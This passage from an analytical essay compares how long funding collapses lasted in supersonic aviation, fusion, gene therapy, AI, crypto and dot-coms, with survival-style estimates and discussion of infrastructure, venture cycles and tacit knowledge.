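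The House voted against further funding by 215 to 204 on 18 March, and the Senate by 51 to 46 six days later. The government had spent about $1 billion (more than $7 billion in 2024 dollars), including the cost of closing the contracts, without getting a finished aircraft. Boeing laid off about 7,000 people, and its suppliers cut several thousand more jobs. Boeing had already lost more than half its Seattle workforce since the late 1960s, mainly because airlines were ordering fewer ordinary jets.

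### Concorde and the ban on flying over land

Concorde carried its first paying passengers in January 1976. Airlines had held options on more than 70 aircraft, but Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs in 1973 and most others followed. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, put Concorde into lasting service, with seven aircraft each. Britain and France spent well over £1 billion on development, several times the original estimate, and recovered very little of it.

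Most Concorde flights were half empty, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). British Airways still made an operating profit on the aircraft from the 1980s, but it did not have to repay the development costs. A Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people. Flights resumed in November 2001, during the slump in air travel after the September 11 attacks, and Concorde retired in 2003.

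The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil flights above Mach 1 over the United States in 1973, after public anger at its sonic boom tests, so Concorde could not fly at supersonic speed there when it entered service. The agency said at the time that it wanted to prevent booms rather than limit speed, according to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). But researchers couldn't identify an acceptable level of boom, and the technology to monitor and control booms was limited, so the FAA restricted speed instead.

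### NASA tries again

NASA spent about $1.5 billion on its High Speed Research programme between 1990 and 1999. It worked with Boeing and other manufacturers towards an airliner that would carry 300 people at Mach 2.4, mostly across oceans, for fares at most about 20% above ordinary ones. The programme first studied whether such a fleet could avoid damaging the ozone layer, then developed quieter engines and materials that could withstand years of heating.

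High Speed Research's budget peaked at roughly $250 million a year, less than a third of the American airliner programme's earlier funding after inflation. In early 1971 that programme had been spending about $210 million a year, or over $800 million in late-1990s dollars.

Boeing cut back its participation in NASA's programme in 1998 after concluding that it couldn't bring a profitable aircraft to market before about 2020. Development would have cost well over $10 billion, and airport noise limits were likely to tighten before the aircraft was ready. NASA, which also needed money for the International Space Station, closed the programme the next year.

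### Why supersonic flight costs so much

Below the speed of sound, pressure waves travel ahead of an aircraft, and the air begins to move aside before the aircraft arrives. Above that speed, the aircraft outruns those waves, so the air compresses abruptly into shock waves, which take energy from the aircraft and add drag. Designers can reduce this drag with thin wings and a long, narrow body, but a narrow body has room for fewer seats.

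The fuel an aircraft burns per mile in steady flight depends on four quantities:

fuel per mile = weight × fuel rate ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × speed)

The lift-to-drag ratio was about 7 for Concorde at Mach 2 and about 17 for an early Boeing 747, so Concorde needed about 2.4 times as much thrust per tonne of weight. Its engines also burned almost twice as much fuel each hour for the same thrust. Concorde therefore burned more than four times as much fuel per tonne each hour, but because it flew more than twice as fast, it burned about twice as much per tonne for each mile.

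Concorde also weighed about twice as much per seat, at 185 tonnes for 100 passengers compared with roughly 350 tonnes for 400. It therefore used about four times as much fuel per seat. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in late 1973 and early 1974, just as airlines were deciding what to buy.

Engines are a further obstacle. A quiet, efficient airliner engine has a wide fan that moves a lot of air fairly slowly, but a wide fan causes too much drag at supersonic speed. A supersonic airliner therefore needs its own engine, which is expensive because few would be sold. If an aircraft and its engine cost $15 billion to develop, recovering that money would add $10 million to the price of each aircraft over 1,500 sales, but $50 million over 300.

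### Was it the ban or the economics?

The case against the ban is that it closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles and gave manufacturers no reward for making a quieter aircraft, because it applied even to jets whose boom never reached the ground. The FAA now calls the ban "an unnecessary restraint on the growth of the U.S. aviation sector". The agency also left manufacturers unsure how quiet a new aircraft would have to be at airports. It proposed noise limits for take-off and landing in 1990, withdrew them in 1994 and proposed new ones in 2020 that it never made final.

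Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner two years before the ban on supersonic flight over land, and the airliner's supporters hadn't counted on such flights. The ban still allowed airlines to cross the Atlantic or Pacific at supersonic speed. Concorde flew the busy route between London and New York, which had many wealthy passengers, yet no manufacturer thought a successor would be profitable.

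The Soviet Union is a rough test of what would have happened without a ban. It allowed the Tu-144 to fly passengers over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata, but the service lasted only seven months, from November 1977 to June 1978. The aircraft was unreliable and used a lot of fuel, and Soviet airlines didn't have to make a profit, so this is weak evidence about what Western airlines would have done. More recently, the American company Aerion designed a business jet that could operate under the ban and won orders for it, but closed in 2021 because it couldn't raise enough money to build the jet.

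The gap therefore lasted so long mostly for economic reasons. The ban probably lengthened it by discouraging work on quiet supersonic flight, but even without the ban, airlines would still have faced Concorde's fuel costs.

### What military aircraft could and couldn't teach

Air forces flew supersonic aircraft throughout the gap, and some of their engineers' work was useful for airliners. Concorde's engine was developed from that of the Vulcan, a British bomber. NASA used the XB-70, an experimental American bomber, to study sonic booms and flight at Mach 3 in the late 1960s. Military work also improved titanium parts, flight controls and methods of predicting airflow. In 2003 a team with military funding reshaped the nose of an F-5 fighter and showed that an aircraft's shape could soften its boom.

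Military engines were harder to transfer to airliners. Most fighters exceed Mach 1 for only minutes at a time, often by burning extra fuel in the exhaust, whereas Concorde cruised at Mach 2 for about two hours on each Atlantic crossing. Air forces can tolerate engines that are loud, use a lot of fuel and need frequent overhauls, so they had little reason to pay for the engines airlines need, which must meet airport noise limits and run for thousands of hours between overhauls.

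The newest supersonic test aircraft use engines that would not suit an airliner. Boom Supersonic, founded in Colorado in 2014, powered its small XB-1 test jet with three old military engines, and NASA's X-59 uses one from a Navy fighter.

### Boom Supersonic and the X-59

XB-1 first exceeded Mach 1 in January 2025 and flew supersonic again on 10 February. Its sonic booms did not reach the ground on either flight. Boom used a technique called Mach cutoff, which relies on the air being warmer near the ground. As a sonic boom travels down into warmer air, it speeds up and bends upwards. If the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level, the sonic boom turns back up before reaching the ground. With the speeds of sound given above, the limit is 760 ÷ 660, or about Mach 1.15, though wind and temperature can raise or lower it.

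Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would fly at Mach 1.7 over water but slow to between Mach 1.1 and 1.3 over land, National Geographic reports. Ordinary airliners fly at about Mach 0.85, so Overture would be roughly twice as fast over water but only about 30% to 50% faster over land.

Boom has had to design its own engine. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and GE, Safran and Pratt & Whitney declined to join, according to the Ukrainian news report *Повернення надзвукової авіації. Прототип двигуна Boom Supersonic розкрутили до 6500 обертів* (InternetUA, 2026). On 21 November 2026, Boom first fired the engine's core, which compresses air, burns fuel and drives the rest of the engine, according to *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (Ryan, 2026). The company hopes to test a complete engine in mid-2027.

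Boom plans to use the core commercially first on the ground, in 42-megawatt gas turbines that it expects to start delivering to AI data centres in mid-2027. Boom Supersonic (2026) has announced a factory that could make about 48 turbines a year, with a combined capacity of 2 gigawatts. The turbines share more than three quarters of their parts with the aircraft engine, so they could reveal faults, as well as earn money, before anyone flies with the engine. But they could also distract Boom from the airliner, and Boom, like the fusion companies, would suffer if AI companies cut their spending.

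Boom had raised roughly $1 billion by the end of 2025, including $300 million that December, mainly for the turbines. It has 130 orders and pre-orders for Overture, most of them options that airlines can drop. Scott Kirby, chief executive of United Airlines, a Boom customer, said of the 2029 target, "It's not going to happen", according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). By September 2026, Boom's target for the first commercial flight was 2030.

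NASA is trying to soften the sonic boom. The long, thin nose of its X-59 keeps the shock waves from merging into two sharp bangs, and witnesses to a supersonic flight in June 2026 heard a "quiet thump". By the end of October the X-59 had made more than 40 flights and reached Mach 1.53, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026). NASA will next measure the noise, then fly the X-59 over communities and ask residents what they think. Bernd Liebhardt of the German Aerospace Center told National Geographic that the design may not prevent the stronger booms that aircraft make when they accelerate or turn.

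### The repeal of the ban

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and replace it with noise standards. The agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). The proposal would let airlines fly faster than sound over land if the boom's pressure at the ground stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot.

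The proposed limit suits Boom's technique better than NASA's. It allows the faint rumble left by Mach cutoff, which NASA compared to street noise, but not quiet thumps that exceed 0.11. The FAA wants more research before it allows those.

The first rule won't be enough to put an airliner into service, because it doesn't cover noise at take-off and landing. Trump's order gave the FAA until 6 December 2026 to propose standards for that noise and until June 2027 to make them final, according to PolicyRisk. Congress is also considering a bill on supersonic flight. An international standard for quiet booms isn't due until 2031, so other countries may keep their own bans for years after the American one ends.

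### The intervals

The main measure is US spending on developing supersonic airliners, in constant dollars. The early 1971 rate of $210 million a year equals about $1.6 billion in 2024 dollars, more than Boom had raised in total in its first eleven years. NASA's spending on the X-59 is far too small to make up the difference. Funding has therefore not recovered after more than 55 years, or longer if it peaked before 1971.

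| Measure | Peak | Trough | Full recovery | Time to trough | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supersonic airliner development | 1971 or earlier | Probably the 1980s | Unfinished | About 10 years or more | More than 55 years |
| NASA supersonic airliner research after 1990 | About 1998 | Early 2000s | Unfinished | A few years | About 28 years so far |

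## The lengths side by side

American supersonic airliners have had the longest funding collapse in the seven fields, at more than 55 years so far. Crypto had the shortest, at three years. The table lists 14 collapses in order of length and gives a minimum length for those that haven't ended.

| Funding | Peak | Trough | Full recovery | Length in years | Fall | Main funder | What ended the boom |
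|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto, first collapse | 2018 | 2019 or 2020 | 2021 | 3 | Probably over half | Token buyers, venture funds | Token prices crashed |
| Private fusion | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 | 4 | About two-thirds | Private investors | Interest rates rose; no deal matched the largest of 2022 |
| Gene therapy, second collapse | 2021 | 2023 or later | Unfinished | 4+ | Over half | Private investors | Treatments sold poorly; interest rates rose |
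| Nanotechnology start-ups | 2008 | 2009 or later | Not by 2012 | 4+ | About 40% | Venture funds | Financial crisis |
| Crypto, second collapse | 2021 | 2023 | Unfinished | 5+ | About 70% | Venture funds | Interest rates rose; FTX failed |
| DARPA's AI budget | 1987 | 1989 or 1990 | Perhaps 1995 | Perhaps 8 | About 40% | Government | New management doubted AI was ready |
| Gene therapy, first collapse | 1999 or 2000 | Unknown | 2012 to 2015 | 12 to 16 | Unknown | Private investors | Accidents exposed unsafe vectors |
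| Inertial fusion | 1980 | 1995 | 1998 | 18 | 49% | Government | Budget cuts |
| Dot-coms | 2000 | 2009 | 2021 | 21 | 84% | Venture funds | Few companies made a profit |
| Telecom networks | 2000 | 2003 or later | Unfinished | 22+ | Over half | Companies and lenders | They had built too much |
| Private AI | 1985 to 1988 | Unknown | Probably after 2012 | About 25 | Unknown | Companies, start-up investors | Expert systems cost too much to maintain |
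| NASA's supersonic airliner research | 1998 | Early 2000s | Unfinished | 28+ | Nearly all | Government | Boeing saw no profitable aircraft |
| Magnetic fusion | 1977 | 1999 | Unfinished | 49+ | 70% | Government | Target dates slipped; oil got cheaper |
| US supersonic airliner | 1971 or earlier | Probably the 1980s | Unfinished | 55+ | Nearly all | Government | Congress cancelled it |

This comparison leaves out three public budgets because there is no clear evidence that any of them fell by a third: US AI funding in the 1970s, NIH's gene therapy spending and the regular budget of the National Nanotechnology Initiative.

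### How the order changes with the measure

Gene therapy funding recovered from its first collapse sooner than dot-com funding did. Activity recovered in the opposite order, with software jobs taking six years and gene therapy trials nine. AI's winter lasted about 25 years measured by private investment, but perhaps only eight measured by DARPA's budget. Supersonic airliners had the longest collapse by every measure.

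The dot-com recovery date also depends on the database. The law firm WilmerHale (2003) counted only $93.8 billion of venture investment for 2000, or about $137 billion in 2018 prices. NVCA now puts the 2018 total at $149.5 billion, so by these figures investment would have recovered in 2018, after 18 years instead of 21. The comparison is risky because newer databases include deals that the older surveys may have missed.

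Defining a collapse as a fall of at least half would remove three cases: DARPA's AI budget, nanotechnology start-ups and inertial fusion, which misses the threshold by one percentage point. Lowering the threshold to a quarter would add the National Nanotechnology Initiative, with funding still below its peak after 15 years.

### Estimating a typical length

Seven of the 14 collapses have no known end. Leaving them out gives a median length of 14 years, and assuming each ended when its data stopped gives 16. Both figures are too low, because the first excludes the supersonic airliner and the second counts it as a recovery.

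The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, handles these cases better. It counts an unfinished collapse for as long as we know it has lasted, then drops it from the calculation without treating it as over.

At three years, all 14 collapses were under way and one ended, so 13/14, or 93%, continued. At four years, one of the remaining 13 ended, which leaves 12/13 of 93%, or 86%. Three unfinished cases then leave the count, because we don't know whether they will last eight years. The next step therefore starts with nine collapses instead of 12. The full calculation uses 14 years for gene therapy's first collapse, 25 for private AI and eight for DARPA:

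| Years since peak | Collapses still in the count | Number that ended | Share that continued | Estimated share still unrecovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 93% |
| 4 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 86% |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 76% |
| 14 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 67% |
| 18 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 57% |
| 21 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 48% |
| 25 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 36% |

The last column falls below 50% at 21 years, so the estimated median is 21 years, seven years longer than the median for the finished cases alone. If the dot-com collapse ended in 2018, the estimate drops to 18 years. If we require a fall of at least half, the estimate rises to 25 years, assuming the two collapses of unknown depth were that deep.

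The method assumes that cases leave the count for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Nanotechnology start-ups may break this assumption, since some of their funding may have returned under other names. The method also assumes that crypto and gene therapy today have the same chance of recovering as older fields had at the same stage.

With so few cases, the estimate is very rough. The standard 95% confidence interval for the share still unrecovered after 21 years runs from about 18% to 77%. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the collapses as independent. The dot-coms and telecom companies fell in the same crash, and rising interest rates hurt crypto, gene therapy and private fusion at about the same time. Using only one collapse per field (the first for crypto and gene therapy, private investment for AI, and the longest for fusion and supersonic flight) gives a median of 25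 years.

### Who paid

Speculators, who buy mainly to resell at a higher price, provided much of the money in crypto's 2018 boom. The collapse that followed was the shortest of the 14, which fits the idea that speculators return as soon as prices rise. But this is a single case, and speculators also bought shares in dot-com companies, where venture investment took 21 years to recover.

The three longest collapses were in public funding. Of the five public collapses, only DARPA's AI budget and inertial fusion have recovered. The nine private collapses have an estimated median length of 21 years, while the public ones have no median yet because most haven't ended.

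However, the three budgets that avoided a collapse were also public. Governments seem slower than private investors both to cut funding and to restore it. An agency with existing laboratories and grants has reasons to continue some funding, but once a budget has shrunk, researchers have to persuade legislators to restore it at the expense of something else. Private investors can triple their spending in a year if they see a chance of profit. Fusion's total funding recovered when private investors arrived, even though the public budget is still below its peak.

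Governments also tend to fund technologies that are too expensive or too far from the market for private investors. Fusion's wait might therefore have been just as long even if companies had paid for it from the start.

### Whether people were already using the technology

Having existing users did not guarantee that funding would recover quickly. Online shopping and internet traffic grew throughout the dot-com crash, and thousands of expert systems stayed in use after investors left, yet both funding collapses lasted more than 20 years. Funding for private fusion recovered in four years, even though the industry had not sold any electricity.

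Having users may still prevent the longest funding collapses. The three that have lasted more than 25 years all involved products that nobody could yet buy: an American supersonic airliner, its proposed successor and fusion power. Customers give a field some income while investors stay away, so existing use seems to protect the work better than the funding. That income helps explain why about half of the dot-coms in Goldfarb and colleagues' sample survived and why software jobs returned so early.

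### What ended the boom

Rising interest rates or a credit crisis contributed to four of the five shortest collapses in the table. Of those four, private fusion recovered in four years, and the other three had lasted four or five years when their data ended. By contrast, the fields that needed a better technique to recover had long collapses. Gene therapy needed safer vectors, AI needed more computing power and data, and magnetic fusion still needs a working reactor.

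Much of this contrast may come from how recently some of the collapses began. A collapse that began in 2021 can't have lasted more than five years, whatever caused it. We also tend to decide on the cause after seeing the outcome. If crypto funding is still low in 2041, people will probably blame the technology rather than the interest rates of 2022.

Accidents and political decisions are harder to judge. Gene therapy's first collapse began with an accident, but it lasted because the vectors were unsafe. The political decisions led to a collapse of perhaps eight years at DARPA and one of more than 55 years in supersonic flight. Congress could have reversed its 1971 vote at any time, but the aircraft would still have used too much fuel.

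Some booms fit none of these causes. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes a "profitability bust", in which a technology benefits its users but companies can't earn enough from it to repay their investors. The dot-coms and gene therapy since 2021 both fit this description. Researchers may then have little left to fix, and recovery depends on finding a better way to charge for the product.

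We can't tell from these cases which explanation matters most, because several apply to the same collapses. The three longest all involved public funding, a product that nobody could buy, and a technique that was unfinished or too expensive. To separate these factors, we would need cases such as a government-funded technology that was already popular when its budget collapsed, and the table has none. With only seven finished collapses and so many ways to group them, some patterns will also appear by chance.

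### Venture capital's swings

Venture capital has been through several cycles, so we can compare collapses involving the same kind of funder. Money raised by US venture funds fell from $5.6 billion in 1989 to $2.1 billion in 1991, according to Science and Engineering Indicators. Fundraising passed its 1989 peak in 1994, even adjusted for inflation, so that collapse lasted five years, compared with 21 years for the one that began in 2000.

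One reason for the difference is the height of the boom. After inflation, fundraising grew by about half in the five years before 1989 but more than ninefold in the five years before 2000, which left a much higher peak to regain.

Venture investment collapsed again after 2021, from $358 billion that year to $169 billion in 2023, a drop of 58% after inflation. The first half of 2026 then set a record, largely because of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* (2026). The 2026 total will almost certainly pass the 2021 peak, five years after the fall began.

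Most companies have seen little of that recovery. Five companies received $195.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). That is more than all US start-ups received in 2023. The number of investors backing companies in their first funding round fell from 8,715 in 2021 to 4,610 in 2025, NVCA reports.

Start-ups first funded during a boom fail more often, but this doesn't prove that their ideas were bad. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (2013), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed 12,285 US start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004. They measured how hot the market was by counting the other start-ups first funded in the same quarter. The chance of bankruptcy was 20% for start-ups funded in a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) and 35% for those funded in a busy one (the 75th).

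But among companies that later went public, those funded in busy quarters were worth about $54 million more when they did. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors take bigger risks when money is plentiful, because if they had just chosen worse companies, the successes should have been smaller too. The same investors changed their choices between quiet and busy periods, and the most experienced ones had the biggest successes.

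Promising new technologies could also have caused both the surge in funding and the extreme results. To test this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at money raised earlier by buyout funds, which purchase established companies. Pension funds and endowments often treat buyouts and venture capital as one category, so both tend to receive more money at the same time, whether or not start-ups have better ideas. The link between plentiful money and riskier start-ups became stronger in this test. The test could still be misleading if buyout funds do well when investors generally are more willing to take risks.

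These findings make it harder to tell why a boom failed. A wave of bankruptcies may mean that the technology doesn't work, or only that investors tried many unlikely ideas at once.

*How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) found that the number of early-stage venture deals falls by about 30% in US recessions, while late-stage deals barely change. It also compared 2.68 million US patents from 1976 to 2017. Patents from early-stage venture-backed companies were normally about three times as likely as ordinary patents to be among the 1% most cited, but only about twice as likely in recessions.

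The decline came from a change in which companies were patenting, not from individual companies becoming less inventive. Start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession showed no clear decline. Investors also shifted towards companies they already owned, perhaps to save cash for them. The fall in deals varied little between industries, which suggests a shortage of money mattered more than a shortage of good ideas. In a revised version, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, Howell and colleagues traced the swings in highly innovative patenting to early-stage investments in start-up hubs.

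Recessions usually last months, so these results may not apply to a collapse that lasts decades. Still, they suggest that established companies can recover while new ones struggle to raise their first funding.

A shortage of money can also spread from one field to another. Howell and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Richard Townsend, who found that venture firms with large internet-era losses were more likely to stop funding companies in other fields, such as biotechnology. But follow-on funding for existing life science companies still rose from $2.1 billion in 1998 to $3.7 billion in 2002, according to MoneyTree Survey (2003). Over the same period, the number of companies in other industries that raised venture money for the first time fell by 62%.

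### A model in which busts need no trigger

A boom might also collapse without an accident, a rate rise or a political decision. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, built a mathematical model of ten related technologies, each linked to about five others. Every technology has a supply, a demand, an amount of investment and a ceiling on demand. Four equations describe how these change:

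change in supply = b × investment − d × supply

change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand ÷ ceiling) − α × supply × demand

change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

change in ceiling = σ × (linked technologies' total demand − own demand), or zero if that is negative

The letters are fixed rates. Demand grows towards its ceiling, but sales satisfy some of it. Sales also attract investment, which increases supply. If supply grows too much, it uses up demand, sales fall, and investment shrinks until demand recovers. The rate α controls how strongly sales reduce demand and attract investment.

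The rate σ measures diffusion, or how quickly growth in one technology creates room for growth in related ones. Better chips, for example, increase the potential market for AI software. In a simpler version of the model, without supply or investment, diffusion causes no busts. Technologies plateau, then start growing again when growth in related technologies makes room for more.

In the full model, faster diffusion can cause busts even if α stays the same. A single technology with a fixed ceiling settles unless α is above about 0.005. In the network, with α at only 0.001, the technologies settle when σ is 0.001 but go through irregular booms and busts when σ is 0.005. The rising ceilings let demand recover quickly, which sets off another rush of investment. The booms and busts generally grow larger until demand collapses to zero.

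The pattern is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later. This would make the date of a bust very hard to predict, even for someone who knew all the equations. Networks in which a few technologies have most of the links become unstable at lower rates of investment or diffusion.

Roman and Bertolotti compare the model's results with 6.1 million sales of NFTs, the tokens behind the digital art boom, between 2017 and 2021. The curves look similar, but the researchers chose the model's rates to illustrate its behaviour rather than fitting them to the data. Their advice to slow investment and share more knowledge between technologies is also hard to reconcile with the full model, in which faster diffusion is one cause of busts. They suggest that spreading the links more evenly would make the network more stable.

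The model leaves out interest rates, governments, accidents and techniques that don't work. In it, investment grows only when a product is already selling, so it can't describe a boom in fusion or early gene therapy, where investors paid for years of research before there was anything to sell. Its time steps don't correspond to months or years, so it can't be used to estimate how long a collapse will last.

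## What infrastructure, talent and military demand explain

People often give three reasons why money returns to some fields sooner than others. The boom may have left sunk infrastructure, meaning equipment and networks that still work after the companies that paid for them fail. Trained people may have stayed in the field. Or the armed forces may have needed the technology, whatever private investors thought of it.

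The evidence is strongest for military demand, where a large study found that government research money draws in private money. It is weaker for talent, because researchers have measured the harm that cuts do to people but not how that harm affects the length of a collapse. It is weakest for infrastructure, which has made later products possible without bringing investors back quickly. None of the three sorts the collapses neatly, as seven of them show:

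| Collapse | Equipment the boom left | Trained people | Military customer | Length in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto, first | Mining machines | Most active developers stayed | None | 3 |
| Gene therapy, first | Little | Many university laboratories carried on | None | 12 to 16 |
| Inertial fusion | Research lasers | Worked mainly at weapons laboratories | Yes | 18 |
| Dot-coms | Fibre, laid by telecom companies | Software jobs returned by 2007 | Minor | 21 |
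| Private AI | Lisp machines, soon outdated | Many continued under other names | DARPA, which cut back | About 25 |
| Magnetic fusion | Test reactors | Teams shrank | None | 49+ |
| US supersonic airliner | No finished aircraft | Boeing laid off about 7,000 | Only for other kinds of aircraft | 55+ |

The two fields that recovered fastest had no military customer, and the boom that left the most useful infrastructure was followed by a 21-year funding collapse. With so few cases, evidence from outside the seven fields matters more.

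### Bubbles that pay for networks

In *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, the economist Carlota Perez (2009) argues that each technological revolution has two halves. In the first, "installation", financiers put more and more money into the new technology for two or three decades, until a bubble forms and bursts. In the second, "deployment", companies across the economy use what the bubble built, and growth is steadier.

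In this theory, bubbles matter because they can fund networks that ordinary investors wouldn't. A railway that stops halfway to the next city has few passengers, so investors have to pay for most of the line before it makes a profit. A patient investor might refuse, but a speculator who plans to sell the shares next month doesn't need to wait for profits. In 1847, during Britain's railway mania, railways took about 7% of national income and nearly 55% of the country's fixed investment.

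In *Productive Bubbles*, William Janeway, an economist at Cambridge and a veteran investor, makes a similar argument. He calls a bubble productive when speculators finance a technology that can transform the economy. Many British railway companies went bankrupt when their shares crashed, but "no one tore up the railways". In the United States, the boom of the 1920s helped raise electricity generating capacity from 13 million to 33 million kilowatts.

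If useful networks brought quick recoveries, the countries that built the most should have recovered first. Perez (2012), in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, dates the recession after each crash:

| What the boom built | Recession | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | 1793–97 | 4 years |
| Railways in Britain | 1848–50 | 2 years |
| Steel railways, steamships and telegraphs worldwide | 1890–95 | 5 years |
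| Roads, cars and electricity: Europe | 1929–33 | 4 years |
| Roads, cars and electricity: United States | 1929–43 | 14 years |

In 1929 the United States led the world in cars and mass production, and it had recently more than doubled its generating capacity. Yet its recession lasted more than three times as long as Europe's. Perez attributes a recession's length to policy rather than infrastructure. In her account, a recession lasts until governments restrain finance and adopt policies that help the new technology spread, and resistance to Roosevelt's New Deal prolonged the American one.

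These are recessions in whole economies, so they are weak evidence of when a single field regains its funding. Five revolutions are also a very small sample, and Perez has to apply her pattern loosely to fit them all. The third had several bubbles in different countries, and the fifth had two, the dot-com bubble and the credit boom that ended in 2008.

Perez observes that after a crash, investors tend to avoid whatever they had been speculating on, which makes a quick return of funding for the technology itself less likely. US technology shares stayed roughly flat for years after the dot-com crash while other shares lifted the market.

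Janeway's work suggests why a network can be very useful and still be a terrible investment. A power station costs a lot to build, but each extra unit of electricity costs very little. Suppose the fuel for a unit costs 1 cent, but the company has to charge 5 cents to cover the cost of the station too. Two competing companies with spare capacity will undercut each other until the price is close to 1 cent, and neither will recover what it spent on building. Governments dealt with this by giving electricity companies local monopolies and regulating their prices.

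The companies that had laid too much fibre by 2000 had the same problem, but without the monopolies. Falling prices made it cheaper to send data but discouraged anyone from investing in more cable. A durable surplus can therefore lengthen the collapse in the industry that built it, because there is little reason to build more until customers use up the spare capacity. This, along with cheaper equipment, may partly explain why telecom investment still hasn't recovered.

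How investors paid for the boom may matter too. In *Pinpointing The AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals* (2025), Janeway separates bubbles in shares from bubbles in debt. When shares crash, the losses fall mostly on shareholders, but bad loans can bring down banks and cut off credit to other borrowers. The dot-coms relied mostly on selling shares and the telecom companies borrowed heavily, yet both collapses lasted more than 20 years. Janeway's distinction probably helps more in predicting how much a bust damages the wider economy than how long a funding collapse lasts.

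Building physical infrastructure doesn't make a boom safer, either. William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed large-scale physical construction. Three in four ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak (Warren and Gildea, 2026, *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*). Examples include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s.

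### Equipment that lasts and equipment that doesn't

Leftover equipment can help a field recover only if it is still useful when demand returns. Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Bubble's Shaky Math* (2025) points out that the fibre from the 1990s still works. Lisp machines, by contrast, were outdated within a few years.

AI data centres are a disputed case. *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, argues that their infrastructure will very probably outlast the companies funding it, as railways and unused fibre did. O'Shei, who teaches programming in Paris, disagrees in *AI infrastructure does not amortize like concrete* (2026). The writer Matteo Raso had calculated that the industry could pay off about $5 trillion of commitments over twenty years at $250 billion a year, and O'Shei replied that AI chips under constant heavy use need replacing about every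 four years.

That would change the bill a great deal. Suppose, as a made-up example, that $3 trillion of the $5 trillion went on chips that last four years, and the other $2 trillion on buildings and power connections that last twenty. If each new set of chips cost as much as the last, replacing everything as it wore out would cost $750 billion a year for chips and $100 billion for the rest. The total of $850 billion is more than three times Raso's figure.

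Chips may last longer than four years in a downturn, because owners who can't afford new ones might keep the old ones running, just as bitcoin miners run any machine that still covers its power bill. But the typical collapse in the seven fields lasted an estimated 21 years, and even chips that survived for eight would be scrap long before a collapse that long ended. The buildings, power stations and grid connections would be much more likely to still be useful by then.

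The equipment that ends a collapse can also come from a different industry. In 2012, Hinton and his students trained AlexNet on two graphics cards designed for video games, using photographs that other researchers had collected from the web. Gamers had paid for developing the chips, and the dot-com boom had helped pay for the web. The AI companies of the 1980s had left almost nothing that Hinton's team could use. AI's recovery therefore depended heavily on infrastructure, but nobody could have predicted it from what AI's own boom had left behind.

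Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* argues that booms leave behind equipment and also produce many inventions at once, as people work on related problems at the same time. Whether a field can still use those inventions years later depends partly on what happens to the people who worked on them.

### Knowledge that leaves with people

A lot of technical skill is hard to write down, and sociologists call it tacit knowledge. Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how they do it, and a beginner with written instructions would still fall off. If a laboratory closes, its papers and drawings survive, but its tacit knowledge leaves with the staff and may disappear when they retire.

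MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied how much tacit knowledge matters in nuclear weapons design, a very demanding field. They interviewed American bomb designers and looked at how other countries had tried to copy the first atomic bombs.

The American atomic bomb was slow to copy, even with detailed written information. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the project top priority, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, and it ended up with a significantly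 different design.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. Producing it would have taken years even if Fuchs could have passed on everything he knew.

Computers didn't remove the need for experienced bomb designers. By the 1990s, American designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still had to use their own judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a summary for newspaper readers, that no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers were left and the number was shrinking fast. They concluded that if a generation of designers retired without training another, a country that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent part of it. They thought people willing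 to take short cuts might still make a crude one fairly quickly.

The supersonic airliner industry may have lost knowledge in this way. An engineer who was 30 when Concorde's engine was under development in 1966 would be 90 now. Boom Supersonic's engineers can read about that engine, but the company can't hire many people who have designed one like it. Relearning the work probably adds years after funding resumes, but fuel costs were the main reason for the lack of funding.

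### How well boom-time skills last

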